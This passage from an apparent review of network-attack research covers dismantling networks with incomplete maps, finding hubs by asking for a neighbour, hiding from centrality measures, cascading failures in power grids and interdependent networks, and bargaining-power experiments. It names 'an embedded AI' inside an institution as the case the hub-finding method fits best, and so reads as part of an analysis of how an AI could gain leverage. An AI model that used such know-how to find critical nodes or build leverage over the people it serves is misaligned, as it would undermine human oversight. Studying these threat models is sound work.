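An attacker can also try to predict the missing links. Tan, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient network disintegration under incomplete information*, deleted links from scale-free networks and then used an algorithm to predict which were missing, on the principle that two nodes with common neighbours are likely to be linked. Adding a suitable number of predicted links made attacks that removed nodes in order of degree more efficient, unless more than about 60% of the links were missing, in which case the predictions were too inaccurate to help.

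When fewer than about 24% of the links were missing, attacks based on the repaired map collapsed the network faster than attacks based on the complete one. Tan and colleagues explain that the predicted links exaggerate the importance of the key nodes. The attacks ranked nodes by degree, which is not the best way to use a complete map, as the comparison of dismantling methods showed. The result therefore doesn't show that a repaired map is better than the best use of full information.

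### Finding hubs by asking for a neighbour

Hubs can be found even without a map of the network. Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, wanted to vaccinate the best-connected people without first identifying them. They proposed choosing a person at random, asking for the name of one contact, and vaccinating that contact. Vaccinating people and attacking nodes are mathematically the same problem, since both remove nodes until the network falls apart.

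The method works because a node with many links is a neighbour of many others. In a star of ten nodes, the centre has nine links and the others have one each, so the average degree is 1.8. Choosing a node at random finds the centre one time in ten. Choosing a node at random and then one of its neighbours finds the centre nine times in ten, because the centre is the only neighbour of every outer node. The node found this way has an average degree of (9 × 9 + 1 × 1)/10 = 8.2.

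A slightly different procedure is to choose a link at random and take the node at one end. In the star, half of all link ends are at the centre, so the average degree is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, a review of research on why people's friends tend to have more friends than they do, point out that the two averages are easily confused. The average over links is κ, the quantity that sets the threshold for random failure, and it can also be written as

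κ = mean degree + (variance of degree) / (mean degree).

In the star, the variance is 5.76, so a neighbour has 1.8 + 5.76/1.8 = 5 links on average. The variance term is positive whenever degrees differ, so neighbours then have more links on average than nodes in general.

The average degree of a node reached by picking a random link and taking one of its ends depends only on the degrees in the network. When we instead ask a random node for a neighbour, the average also depends on which nodes are linked to each other. Asking is better at finding hubs when they link mainly to nodes with few links, as in a star network, and worse when they link mainly to one another.

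If links are random once the degrees are fixed, asking randomly chosen people to name a contact selects nodes in proportion to their degree. This corresponds to α = 1 in the model of Gallos and colleagues, and the thresholds agree. For exponents between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues calculated that removing the named contacts instead of random nodes lowers the share that must be removed from nearly 100% to about 25%. More questions than removals are needed, because many contacts are named more than once. With an exponent of 2.5, the number of questions is about 81% of the number of nodes, or about 40% if each person names more than one contact.

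Lee and Jo describe several tests on real data. In a network of three million bus passengers in Singapore, randomly chosen passengers had been in contact with an average of 239 others, while randomly chosen contacts of those passengers had been in contact with an average of 442. Manzo and van de Rijt simulated epidemics in networks based on a French survey of 2,029 people, with ten vaccinations a day. The number infected at the peak was 437 without vaccination, 174 when they vaccinated people at random, 62 when they vaccinated contacts of random people, and 16 when they vaccinated the best connected. In these simulations, vaccinating contacts therefore provided much, but not all, of the benefit of knowing the whole network.

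A field trial in 176 Honduran villages gave a more mixed result. Airoldi and Christakis directed a health programme either at randomly chosen people or at people whom others had named as friends. Targeting friends was more efficient for 34 of the 117 outcomes they measured.

Asking for a neighbour finds well-connected nodes, but these are not always the most damaging ones to remove. In the earlier example of two groups joined by a go-between, node x, the most damaging single node to remove is x. A random choice finds x about 9% of the time, while asking for a neighbour finds it less than 4% of the time, because only the two contact nodes are linked to it.

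Asking for a neighbour is the most relevant of these models for an embedded AI, because anyone who holds a position inside an institution can usually see whom that position deals with. Finding a hub this way doesn't give access to it.

### When nodes are missing from the map

Results on real criminal networks are much less favourable to the attacker. Yeung, Di Clemente and Lambiotte (2025), in *Garbage in Garbage out*, simulated police attempts to break up four such networks, with 17 to 139 members. Links were concentrated on a few people in a New York cocaine ring and the group behind the Madrid train bombings, and were spread more evenly in a London gang and a network of the 'Ndrangheta, an Italian mafia.

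Yeung and colleagues hid some network members at random and ranked the rest with nine methods, including CoreHD and Collective Influence. When 20% of the members were missing, even the leading methods did badly. Performance suffered most in the London and 'Ndrangheta networks, where methods that had worked well on complete data did poorly even when relatively little was missing. Wrong links mattered far less, and giving each person one made only a marginal difference.

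These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because an attack's success depends mostly on how far the hubs stand out and whether they appear on the attacker's map. A hub can still rank first on a map that omits three quarters of its links, but an attacker can't rank a node that the map omits entirely. If a fifth of the nodes are missing at random, an attacker who needs five particular nodes has only a 33% chance of finding all five on the map (0.8^5).

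An attacker who overlooks a single hub may have to remove many more nodes to break a network, especially if the network depends heavily on that hub. Xiao and Xiao (2006), in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, removed nodes in descending order of degree from an internet map of 6,470 nodes, and the network broke after losing 2.7% of them. When the attack missed only the largest hub, which had 1,458 links, the threshold rose to 30%. In a model network of 10,000 nodes grown by preferential attachment, whose largest hub had 386 links, the same omission raised the threshold from 14% to 21%.

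The model of Gallos and colleagues leaves out this risk, because every node in it remains available for removal and a large hub is almost certain to be chosen eventually. The same is true of the model in which the attacker sees n nodes at a time.

In *Immunization strategies in networks with missing data* (2020), Rosenblatt, Smith and colleagues measured how gradually the advantage of targeting hubs disappears as more of the network is hidden. They simulated epidemics in networks of 1,000 people, modelled on people at high risk of HIV in Colorado Springs, and hid up to 80% of the people. Without vaccination, an outbreak reached 58% of the population on average. Vaccinating the 15% of people with the most known links reduced this to 11% when the whole network was known and to 42% when 80% of the people were hidden.

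Targeting always worked better than vaccinating at random, but its advantage depended on hubs. When 40% of the people were missing from the network data and the vaccine covered 10%, choosing by degree reduced the outbreak by 13 percentage points more than choosing at random did. In networks modelled on school friendships, which have no large hubs, the advantage was 5 points.

Once somewhere between 40% and 80% of people were missing from the map, asking people for contacts became the best method, provided that they could name contacts who were not on it. Gaps in the map therefore matter less when the people on it can identify those who are missing. This may not be possible in every network. Firms, for example, often don't know their own indirect suppliers.

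Partial knowledge of a network's structure is more useful for causing serious damage than for breaking the network up completely. In the scale-free networks of Melchionna and colleagues, removing only the few most obvious hubs halved the largest component, but breaking up the rest required ranking many nodes that were harder to tell apart.

### Deliberate concealment

Most of these models assume that errors fall on nodes and links regardless of their importance. That assumption fails when people conceal themselves deliberately, because the people most worth finding have the strongest reason to hide. Gallos and colleagues note that in criminal networks the people with the most links may be the least known, in which case α is negative.

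A member of a network can hide their importance without seeing the whole network. *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) showed that a member can move down the centrality rankings by changing a few links among their own contacts, and still reach most of the network through the contacts that remain. Finding the best changes is computationally hard for closeness and betweenness, but a simple rule of thumb worked well. *Network Members Can Hide from Group Centrality Measures* (Waniek and Rahwan, 2023) extended the result to groups that hide their combined importance by dropping links, and found that this works best in small, sparse networks.

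Such rewiring changes the network itself as well as the attacker's picture of it. When Yeung and colleagues repeatedly applied the 2016 method to the leaders of the two centralised networks, the networks became harder to break, because some of the leaders' links had moved to other members and the networks depended on the leaders less. One or two rounds had no effect, and the method barely changed the networks that were already decentralised.

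Keeping a hub off the map without changing its links leaves the network still dependent on it, but an attacker who misses the hub faces the problem that Xiao and Xiao measured. Asking people to name a neighbour can partly get around this, because it relies on what others report. Cohen and colleagues expected this method to be harder to manipulate than one that asks people how many contacts they have. It fails if a hub's contacts also keep quiet, and Xiao and Xiao's result suggests that hiding a few hubs this way could matter more than many random errors.

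## From lost connections to lost function: load, cascades and linked networks

So far, a network has counted as broken when its largest component became small. But most networks exist to deliver something, such as electricity or messages, and delivery can fail while nearly every node is still connected. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers track the largest component because they assume a system must at least be connected to work. It adds that the field has not agreed on how to measure a system's health, or on the size at which the remaining pieces count as a failure.

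Connectivity can overstate damage as well as understate it. When a power grid splits in two, each half may keep serving its customers if it has enough generators. A grid still in one piece can leave a city dark if the remaining lines can't carry enough power to it. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) measures lost function more directly, by adding up the electricity demand in every fragment where supply and demand are so far apart that the frequency of the current would change by more than 1 hertz per second.

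### How one removal overloads other nodes

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, gave each node a limited capacity. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path, so the load L on a node is its betweenness. The capacity of node j is

C_j = (1 + α) L_j,

where α is the tolerance. A node with α = 0.2 can handle 20% more than its normal load. Motter and Lai made capacity proportional to load because capacity is expensive.

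A cascade then runs as follows:

1. Remove one node. The traffic that passed through it takes other paths.
2. Recalculate the load on every remaining node.
3. Remove every node whose load now exceeds its capacity.
4. Repeat from step 2 until no node is overloaded.

Load changes the outcome in the earlier example of two groups joined by a go-between, x. In the version where a chain of two nodes provides a second, longer route, all 12 remaining nodes stay connected after x is removed if load is ignored. Now suppose every node has a tolerance of 1, so it can carry twice its normal load. Each chain node normally has a load of 9, because most traffic between the groups goes through x. Without x, all that traffic has to use the chain, and the load on each chain node rises to 30, above its capacity of 18. The two group members at the ends of the chain also fail, because the load on each rises from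 10.5 to 28 and its capacity is 21. These four failures separate the groups, and the largest component has four nodes.

Motter and Lai simulated scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with an exponent of 3. With a tolerance of 0.2, removing one node with a very high load shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even with a tolerance of 1, the largest component shrank by more than 20%. Removing one node at random did little damage on average. In a network where every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal caused a cascade, even with a tolerance of 0.05.

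These figures are far more alarming than the dismantling counts, where an attacker typically had to remove about a tenth of the nodes. But they depend heavily on the tolerance and on the assumption that nobody reduces traffic or sensibly reroutes it during the cascade.

A cascade can start from a node that is not a hub. Motter and Lai also tested a map of an American power grid with 4,941 nodes, whose degrees are fairly even. Removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes cut the largest component to less than half its original size, even with a tolerance of 1, but removing one of the best-connected nodes did not start a large cascade. *Network Overload due to Massive Attacks* (2018) found that a node's load depends mainly on its degree in randomly wired networks. But the grid's loads were more uneven than those of random networks with the same degrees, so its wiring must matter too.

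A network that stays connected under attack can still distribute its load poorly. Oshida and Ihara (2007), in *Structural dependence of robustness and load tolerance in scale-free networks*, compared networks of 1,000 nodes that had the same degrees but different wiring. When hubs linked mainly to other hubs, the network stayed connected longer under attack than the other scale-free networks, but its traffic became highly concentrated on a few nodes. When hubs linked mainly to nodes with few links, the network broke up somewhat sooner but spread its load much more evenly.

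All these models concern traffic that can take another path. Losses also spread between banks through unpaid debts and between firms through missing parts, but they follow different rules.

### Tests on power grids

Electricity divides among all the parallel routes between generators and customers, according to Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws, rather than following only the shortest path. The failure of one line can therefore overload another far away. This makes power grids a good test of whether scores based only on a network's shape predict damage.

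Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, simulated 40 areas of a North American grid, each with 336 to 1,473 nodes, and a standard test network. They removed up to ten nodes from each network in five orders: at random, by degree, by betweenness, by power carried starting with the highest, and by power carried starting with the lowest.

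They measured the damage in three ways. Two of the measures, average path length and connectivity loss, used only the network's shape. Connectivity loss is the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach. The third measure was the size of the blackout in a model that recalculated power flows after each failure, disconnected overloaded lines, and cut generation or demand to keep the two in balance.

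Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72% of demand, compared with 20% for ten random removals and 5% for removing the nodes that carried the least power. Targeted removals did more damage than random ones by all three measures, but the most damaging target depended on the measure. Removing the nodes with the highest betweenness did the most damage by path length, removing those with the highest degree did the most by connectivity loss, and removing those that carried the most power did the most by blackout size.

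The measures also agreed poorly on individual cases. Across all simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.48, so one explains less than a quarter of the variation in the other. For removals in order of betweenness, the correlation was 0.14. Many removals that cut off less than 10% of connections to generators led to very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues conclude that connectivity loss roughly predicts only the minimum size of a blackout.

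Ten nodes are about 1.4% of an average area in this study. An attacker may therefore need to remove far fewer nodes to stop a network from working than to break it into small pieces, so the argument's second premise is stronger for grids than it appears from the dismantling counts. However, finding the most damaging order of removal required knowing the power flows, which a map of the links does not show. The simulations also treated each area as a separate network, so neighbouring areas could not help.

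*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) found a similar pattern in four other grid models. Network structure partly predicted which lines took part in simulated cascades, but the amount of unserved demand depended on it only weakly. When lines were ranked by betweenness, a randomly chosen cascade line ranked above a randomly chosen other line between 59% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranking was weakest in a dense grid with many alternative routes.

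The largest of these studies, *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017), examined where cascades spread. Yang and colleagues modelled a continental system of more than 100,000 transmission lines in 46 snapshots covering different years, seasons and levels of demand. In each simulated event they removed three lines at random, then let overheated lines fail one at a time, recalculating the flows after each failure. They checked the cascade sizes against historical outage records.

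One study of power grids distinguished lines that fail because of overload from lines that lose power only because other lines have failed. The second kind was 3.77 times as common. Only 10.8% of the links between locations failed from overload in at least one snapshot, and a fifth of those, or 2.16% of all links, accounted for about 85% of the overload failures. In a typical snapshot, well under 1% of lines were vulnerable.

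The vulnerable 2% are the lines through which cascades spread, but random events started the cascades, so an attacker who disabled those lines would not necessarily cause a large blackout. Large cascades were more likely when the initial failures were close to one another and to a vulnerable line. The set of vulnerable lines also changed with conditions, and few lines were vulnerable in every snapshot. The average size of a cascade varied by a factor of ten to a hundred between snapshots, so the same three failures could have no effect on one day and cause a large blackout on another.

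Network structure did partly predict which lines would fail. Lines on branches connected to the rest of the grid at a single point almost never failed from overload, because no rerouted power passes through them. Between 7% and 19% of the more central lines were vulnerable. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same researchers, found that some lines tend to fail together, often in surprisingly large groups. A score that ranks lines individually misses these groups, just as individual centrality scores miss the best combination of nodes to remove.

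### Two networks that depend on each other

Failure in one network can also cause failure in another. A power grid, for example, needs a communication network to control it, and the communication network needs power. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010). Their model has two networks, A and B, of equal size. Each node in A is paired at random with one node in B, and the two depend on each other. A node works only if it belongs to the largest component of its own network and its partner works.

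The cascade starts with a random failure in A:

1. Some nodes in A fail, and so do their partners in B.
2. The losses break A into pieces. Nodes outside its largest component fail, along with their partners in B.
3. B has now lost more nodes and breaks into pieces of its own. Nodes outside its largest component fail, along with their partners in A.
4. The failures pass back and forth until both networks have the same set of working nodes, or none.

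For random networks, one equation describes the final state. Let a be the average degree, p the fraction of nodes that survive the initial failure, and u the chance that a surviving node has a link into the largest component of its own network. For a single network,

u = 1 − e^(−a·p·u),

and the largest component contains a fraction p·u of the original nodes. For a coupled pair with the same average degree, the equation becomes

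u = 1 − e^(−a·p·u²),

and the working component contains p·u². The square appears because a neighbour is useful only if it is connected in both networks.

The square also explains why the collapse is abrupt. When u is small, u² is much smaller, so a small working component can't sustain itself. As more nodes fail, the largest component of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas in a coupled pair it shrinks to a certain size and then disappears all at once.

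A coupled pair keeps a large component only if p is greater than 2.4554/a, compared with 1/a for a single random network. Just before the collapse, the working component still contains 1.2564/a of the nodes. For an average degree of 4, the results are:

| | One network | Coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest surviving fraction that keeps a large component | 0.25 | 0.614 |
| Breakdown threshold for random failure | 75% | 38.6% |
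| Share of nodes in the working component just before breakdown | close to 0 | 31% |

If 38% of the nodes fail, about 37% of the original nodes are still working when the cascade ends, but if 39% fail, none are.

The collapse takes many rounds. Suppose 40% of the nodes in A fail, which leaves 60% of the pairs. In a single network, 53% of all nodes would remain in the largest component and the damage would stop there. In the coupled pair, the share still working falls to 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% in the first four rounds. The decline then slows to one or two percentage points a round for some time before speeding up again, and after about fifteen rounds nothing is left. *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (2025) found that the average number of failures per round stays constant exactly at the threshold, so an operator watching only the failure rate could not tell whether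 the system was about to recover or collapse.

### Why hubs stop protecting the network

Hubs make a single network more tolerant of random failure. But when Buldyrev and colleagues compared pairs of coupled networks with an average degree of 4, they found that the more widely the degrees varied, the fewer random failures a pair could withstand.

When two networks depend on each other at random, a hub in one usually depends on an ordinary node in the other. In the scale-free networks described earlier, with an exponent of 2.5, about 65% of the nodes have a single link, so a hub with thousands of links has about a 65% chance of depending on one of them. That node fails as soon as its only neighbour does, and the hub fails with it, even though the hub's own links are intact.

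Of two networks with the same average degree, the one with larger hubs must also have more nodes with few links. In a single network the hubs more than make up for these weak nodes, but in a coupled pair any weak node that fails can make its partner fail too. Buldyrev and colleagues showed that even for exponents between 2 and 3, where a very large single network can lose almost all its nodes at random and stay connected, a coupled pair collapses after losing a limited fraction.

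This result assumes that nodes in the two networks are paired at random. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2015) cites studies which found that linked networks are more robust if nodes with similar degrees depend on each other, or if the best-connected dependent nodes have a backup. Connecting a major power station to a major control centre may therefore avoid much of the problem.

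### Partial dependence, backups and repair

Few real networks depend on each other completely. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010), in *Interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which only a fraction of the nodes in each depended on the other. The networks still collapsed abruptly when coupling was strong. When it was weak, failures still passed back and forth, but the largest component shrank gradually to zero.

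Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give the dividing line for two random networks with average degree a:

q_c = 1 − (√(2a + 1) − 1)/a,

where q is the fraction of nodes that depend on the other network. For an average degree of 4, q_c is 0.5, so the collapse is gradual if fewer than half the nodes are dependent. Their model removes nodes from both networks at the start, which makes a fully coupled pair break after each network loses about 22% of its nodes. At half coupling each can lose 50%, compared with 75% for a single network.

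*Percolation of Partially Interdependent Scale-free Networks* (2012) found that when networks with broad degree distributions break down, their largest component can shrink suddenly and then decline gradually to zero.

Bashan and colleagues modelled networks laid out in space as square grids whose nodes link only to their nearest neighbours, and found that even slight dependence between such networks made their collapse abrupt. This is worrying because power grids and computer networks are also laid out in space. But the model matches dependent nodes at random, however far apart they are. A real telephone exchange is more likely to depend on a nearby substation, so a local failure would tend to stay local.

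Backups can remove the abrupt collapse. In *Eradicating Catastrophic Collapse in Interdependent Networks via Reinforced Nodes*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2016) gave some randomly chosen nodes their own supply, so that they and any fragment attached to them kept working when cut off. For two random networks, reinforcing 17.56% of the nodes was always enough to make the decline gradual, whatever the average degree. Two scale-free networks with an exponent of 2.7 needed about 8.6%. The requirement rises with the number of networks, and their formula gives about 35% for three random networks that depend fully on one another. They note that their model leaves out overloads, so these figures don't show how much backup a real power grid needs.

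Di Muro and colleagues studied repair during the cascade. In each round, their model has a fixed probability of repairing each pair of failed partners that both border the working part of their networks. After a small initial failure, the system survives without repair. After a larger one, it recovers fully if the repair probability is above a critical value and collapses completely if it is below. Beyond a certain amount of damage, no repair probability is enough. The model assumes that crews work as fast as failures spread, which is unlikely when lines trip within seconds. *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks* (2018) addresses this by connecting small fragments to the main component before they fail. The method adds connections in only one of the two networks, such as a communication network, where they are faster and cheaper to make than in a power grid.

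Laboratory physics supports the basic mechanism. The review *Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that experiments on coupled layers of superconducting material confirmed the predicted abrupt transition. These experiments can show that the mathematics describes a physical process, but not that power and communication networks are coupled in the same way.

The main evidence against applying the model to infrastructure comes from Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They joined a realistic grid of 2,383 nodes to a communication network, varied the share of grid nodes with a communication link, and removed 5% of the nodes at random. In a model like that of Buldyrev and colleagues, more coupling always made the system more fragile. In a model that calculated power flows and let a control centre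 use the communication network to reduce supply or demand when lines overloaded, more coupling made it more robust. This held even when a loss of power could also disable communication nodes.

Korkali and colleagues found that coupling did harm in only one of their three power-flow models. That model shut down the generators and customers at a node as soon as its communication link failed, which they describe as contrary to normal engineering practice. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) used a different model and found that adding some connections between two grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because the other could absorb excess load, but that too many connections raised the chance again.

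Whether coupling protects a system therefore depends on what the links between the networks do during a failure. In the simulations of Korkali and colleagues, the control centre either sends helpful commands or can't reach the equipment. They don't model a control centre that stays connected but sends harmful commands, which Doyle and colleagues called "failing on". The links that let a well-run control centre stop a cascade would also carry those commands.

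## Exchange-network experiments on centrality and bargaining power

The argument's third premise is that a node's centrality measures the leverage of whoever holds it and keeps it running. Sociologists have tested this idea since the 1970s by having people bargain in small networks. The best-known early counterexample comes from a 1983 study by Cook and colleagues.

### The centre of a line of five

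The experiment placed five people in a line, A–B–C–B–A. Each pair of neighbours could divide 24 points if they agreed on the shares. The two people at the ends were also linked to each other, but could divide only 8 points. Each person could make only one deal per round.

Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel describe the procedure in *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments. Participants kept the same position in the network throughout and exchanged offers and counter-offers until they agreed or ran out of time. A pair that failed to agree got nothing. Cook and colleagues also limited what participants knew, so that ideas about fairness would influence the bargaining less.

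The middle person, C, has the highest betweenness in the line (4, against 3 for each B and 0 for each A), as well as the highest closeness and eigenvector centrality. But the two Bs won the best terms, which C should have won if centrality gave leverage.

Cook and colleagues also ran computer simulations of this network and three larger ones. In the larger networks, C has links to three Bs, and each B has one, two or three As of its own. The table shows how many of the 24 points a B kept on average.

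| Network | B's points in a deal with C | B's points in a deal with A |
|---|---|---|
| 5 people, experiment | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 people, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
| 7 people, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 people, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 people, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

An even split would give 12 points each, so B got more than half in every case. The 20 points in the last row are probably close to the maximum. Two As who dealt with each other could get 4 points each, so neither had much reason to accept less from a B.

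The Bs' advantage was much smaller among real people than in the simulations: the Bs got 58% of the points in deals with C and 64% in deals with A. The simulated results depend on the rules programmed into the traders. The averages cover only completed deals, leaving out rounds in which C or an A got nothing, so they may understate how well the Bs did overall.

### Leverage as other people's lack of alternatives

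Cook and colleagues based their work on the sociologist Richard Emerson's power-dependence theory, which holds that one person's power over another equals the other's dependence on them. Dependence is greater when the other person values what is on offer, and smaller when they can get it elsewhere.

Emerson also distinguished two kinds of connection between exchanges. In a negatively connected network, a deal with one person rules out a deal with another, as it did here, where the limit was one deal per round. In a positively connected network, a deal with one person does not prevent a deal with another and may even be necessary for it, as when a person has to receive news before passing it on.

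The line of five shows how negative connection weakens the centre. Without the small link between the As, every link has a B at one end. Each deal uses up one B, so at most two deals can take place in a round. Both Bs can always find a partner, while C and the two As compete for the two Bs.

C has two possible partners, but neither needs C, because each B can trade with an A who has no other partner. As in the earlier example of one seller and two buyers, whoever is left out would gain by offering better terms, so the bidding continues until the Bs keep almost everything.

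### Bonacich's measure and the sign of β

In the family of measures that Bonacich proposed in response to this experiment, a node's score is

c_i = Σ (α + β c_j),

where the sum runs over the node's neighbours j. Each neighbour contributes a fixed amount α, plus β times its own score. In matrix form,

c = α(I − βR)^(−1) R1,

where R has a 1 for every linked pair and 0 elsewhere, I is the identity matrix, and the final 1 is a column of ones. The constant α only rescales the scores, so it can be set to 1. For the line of five, the equations are then

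- A = 1 + βB
- B = 2 + β(A + C)
- C = 2 + 2βB

| Measure | A | B | C | B | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Bonacich, β = 0.5 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Bonacich, β = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bonacich, β = −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 0, the score is just the node's degree. Solving the equations for any β gives

B − C = −β/(1 − 3β²).

Bonacich restricts β to a range that depends on the network. For this line, the range is about −0.58 to 0.58, and the denominator is positive throughout it. C, the centre, therefore ranks first when β is positive. It falls behind B when β is negative, and at β = −0.5 it ties for last.

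When β is positive, it can represent the chance that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact. The score is then the expected number of messages a person causes, directly and indirectly. With β = 0.5, this is 16 for C and 8 for each A. Well-connected neighbours raise the score because they pass messages on to more people.

When β is negative, well-connected neighbours lower a person's score, because they have other people to deal with. The score rises again if those other people are also well connected, because they can deal elsewhere. A person can therefore gain leverage when their neighbours have no one else to deal with, or when their neighbours' other partners are in demand.

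The further β is from zero, the more the score depends on distant parts of the network. Bonacich illustrates this with a small hierarchy in which a manager has one subordinate, who has two of their own. When β is low, meaning that orders rarely travel more than one step, the subordinate scores higher because they have two direct reports. Once β exceeds 0.5, the manager scores higher.

The measure fits the five-person experiment but not all of the simulations. In the seven-person network, the scores keep the same proportions for every value of β, and the centre always scores highest, although the Bs earned more in the simulation. To fix this, Bonacich let the As count towards the Bs' scores but not the reverse, a change he acknowledged was ad hoc. Even then, the Bs scored highest only when β was −0.4 or lower.

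Bozzo and Franceschet (2015), in *A theory on power in networks*, define a node's power as the sum of the reciprocals of its neighbours' power, a score with no β to choose. They show that Bonacich's measure with a negative β is a first approximation to this score. A simpler approximation is the sum of the reciprocals of the neighbours' degrees. If everyone divides their attention evenly among their contacts, this sum is the total attention a person receives.

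In the five-person line, each B gets 1.5, C gets 1 and each A gets 0.5. This matches the order in the experiment, where C kept about 10 points per deal and an A about 8.6. Cook and colleagues had expected C and the As to be equally weak. But this approximation also fails on the seven-person network, where it gives the centre a higher value (1.5) than each B (about 1.33).

Choosing the sign of β requires knowing what the links are for. In Bonacich and Rodan's exchange, *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, Bonacich recommends a positive β for anything that spreads through a network, such as information or popularity, and a negative β where people can exploit neighbours who have few alternatives. Rodan warns that in some networks the two signs give nearly the same ranking, so researchers could find support in the data whether they assume that powerful contacts are harmful or helpful.

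Bonacich also found a historical case that fits a negative β. He and Roy studied railroads that shared directors in the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The railroads at the centre of the whole network were not especially powerful, because the powerful firms were at the centres of separate groups of companies.

### Who gets left out

David Willer, Barry Markovsky and their colleagues criticised power-dependence theory but reached similar predictions with a different method. In 1988, Markovsky, Willer and Patton introduced an index that counts the paths leading out from a node, adding those of odd length and subtracting those of even length. In the line of five, C has two paths of length one and two of length two, so it scores 0. Each B scores 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, and each A scores 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0. Bonacich's measure gives the same scores at β = −0.5. In the seven-person network, where Bonacich's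 measure needed a correction, the index also gives 2 to each B and 0 to everyone else.

Markovsky and others later explained power by the risk of being left out of a deal. In strong-power networks, such as the line of five, some people can never be left out while others constantly are. In weak-power networks, risks and profits are more equal. In a line of four, for example, everyone can close a deal in the same round, and the people at the ends miss out only if the two in the middle deal with each other.

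Skvoretz and Willer compared four theories on six small networks in 1993. They found that someone who could close only one deal, and who had several neighbours with no other partner, took the larger share. The share fell when that person could close more deals.

The theories agree more on which people are strong than on how strong those people are. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a 2008 comparison of ten theories in which the best was a version of the path index combined with a measure of how strongly people resist bad offers. Cook and Yamagishi's theory, based on power-dependence, came ninth. An earlier version of the winning theory assumed that people with more links would get better terms, other things being equal. Emanuelson tested this assumption in *Current Research in Social Psychology*. Among people with an advantage, those with more links did not gain significantly more, and the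 theory was more accurate without the assumption.

A larger experiment, *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks* (Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, 2010), found that degree does matter when it varies widely. It consisted of 54 games at the University of Pennsylvania, each with 36 people. Each link was worth $2 if the two people agreed on a split within 60 seconds, and each person could close only a limited number of deals.

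In the networks with very uneven degrees and a limit of one deal each, a person's share of a deal rose with their degree (correlation 0.59) and fell with the average degree of their neighbours (−0.60). Emanuelson found no effect, possibly because degree helps to determine who has an advantage but adds little among those who already have one.

Parts of the network that people could not see also affected their results. In one network, six people, in two sets of three, had six links each, and all their neighbours had seven. The first set's neighbours also had links to people with no other partner, and this set got an average of 35% of a deal. The second set, whose neighbours had links to a tightly connected group instead, got 57%. The sample was small, but the result is what power-dependence theory predicts, because the first set's neighbours could easily find someone desperate for a deal.

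The limit on deals produced much of the inequality. In an earlier session without limits, 82% of deals were even splits, compared with a third in the main session. In a network where everyone had four links, people who could close only one deal took 57% in deals with people who could close three. Someone who can deal with everyone doesn't need to turn anyone away, so their partners don't have to outbid one another. A hub with enough capacity to serve all its customers may therefore have little leverage over them.

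People also bargained less ruthlessly than the theory assumes. It predicts that anyone with two or more neighbours who have no other partner will take nearly everything. That should have happened in at least 30 deals in these networks, but only ten gave one side more than 90%.

### Traders whom others cannot bypass

In the experiments described so far, neighbours divide points between themselves. A different kind of leverage is possible when goods have to pass through several people between seller and buyer. Choi, Galeotti and Goyal (2017), in *Trading in Networks*, studied this case with a model and experiments. They call a trader critical if every path between the buyer and the seller runs through them. A critical trader is usually also a cut node of the network, but a trader can be critical for one buyer and seller and not for another.

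Each trade was worth 100 tokens. All potential intermediaries named a price at the same time, and the trade took the cheapest path if its total cost was 100 tokens or less. In the model, whenever trade takes place, the intermediaries together get either all 100 tokens or nothing, and they get all 100 if there is a critical trader. The model does not determine how they divide the money, and in some equilibria the critical traders charge nothing while the other intermediaries take it all.

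Choi and colleagues ran experiments to see which outcomes people actually reach. They used rings of four, six and ten people, which always have two competing paths, and a ring of six with two extra nodes attached to each member. The extra nodes could reach the rest of the network only through their ring member, which made that member critical for any trade involving them.

| Situation | Share of the trade's value taken by intermediaries |
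|---|---|
| Ring of four, no critical trader | about 5% |
| Larger rings, no critical trader | 10–20% |
| Ring with extra nodes, no critical trader | about 28% |
| Ring with extra nodes, competing paths and one or two critical traders | 62–83% |
| One path with two critical traders | about 96%, divided roughly evenly |
| One critical trader and nobody else | 99% |

When critical and non-critical traders took part in the same trade, the critical ones received 67% to 80% of the fees, although they were never in the majority. In one arrangement, a critical trader charged about 50 tokens. The rest of the route could follow either of two branches, one with a single trader who charged about 24 and one with three traders who charged about 8 each. Both branches therefore cost about 24 tokens, and competition between them kept that price low.

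The 99% figure probably overstates what a critical trader could get in practice, because the buyer and the seller in the experiment could not refuse or bargain over a price below 100 tokens. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may also have felt entitled to the money because of their place in the network.

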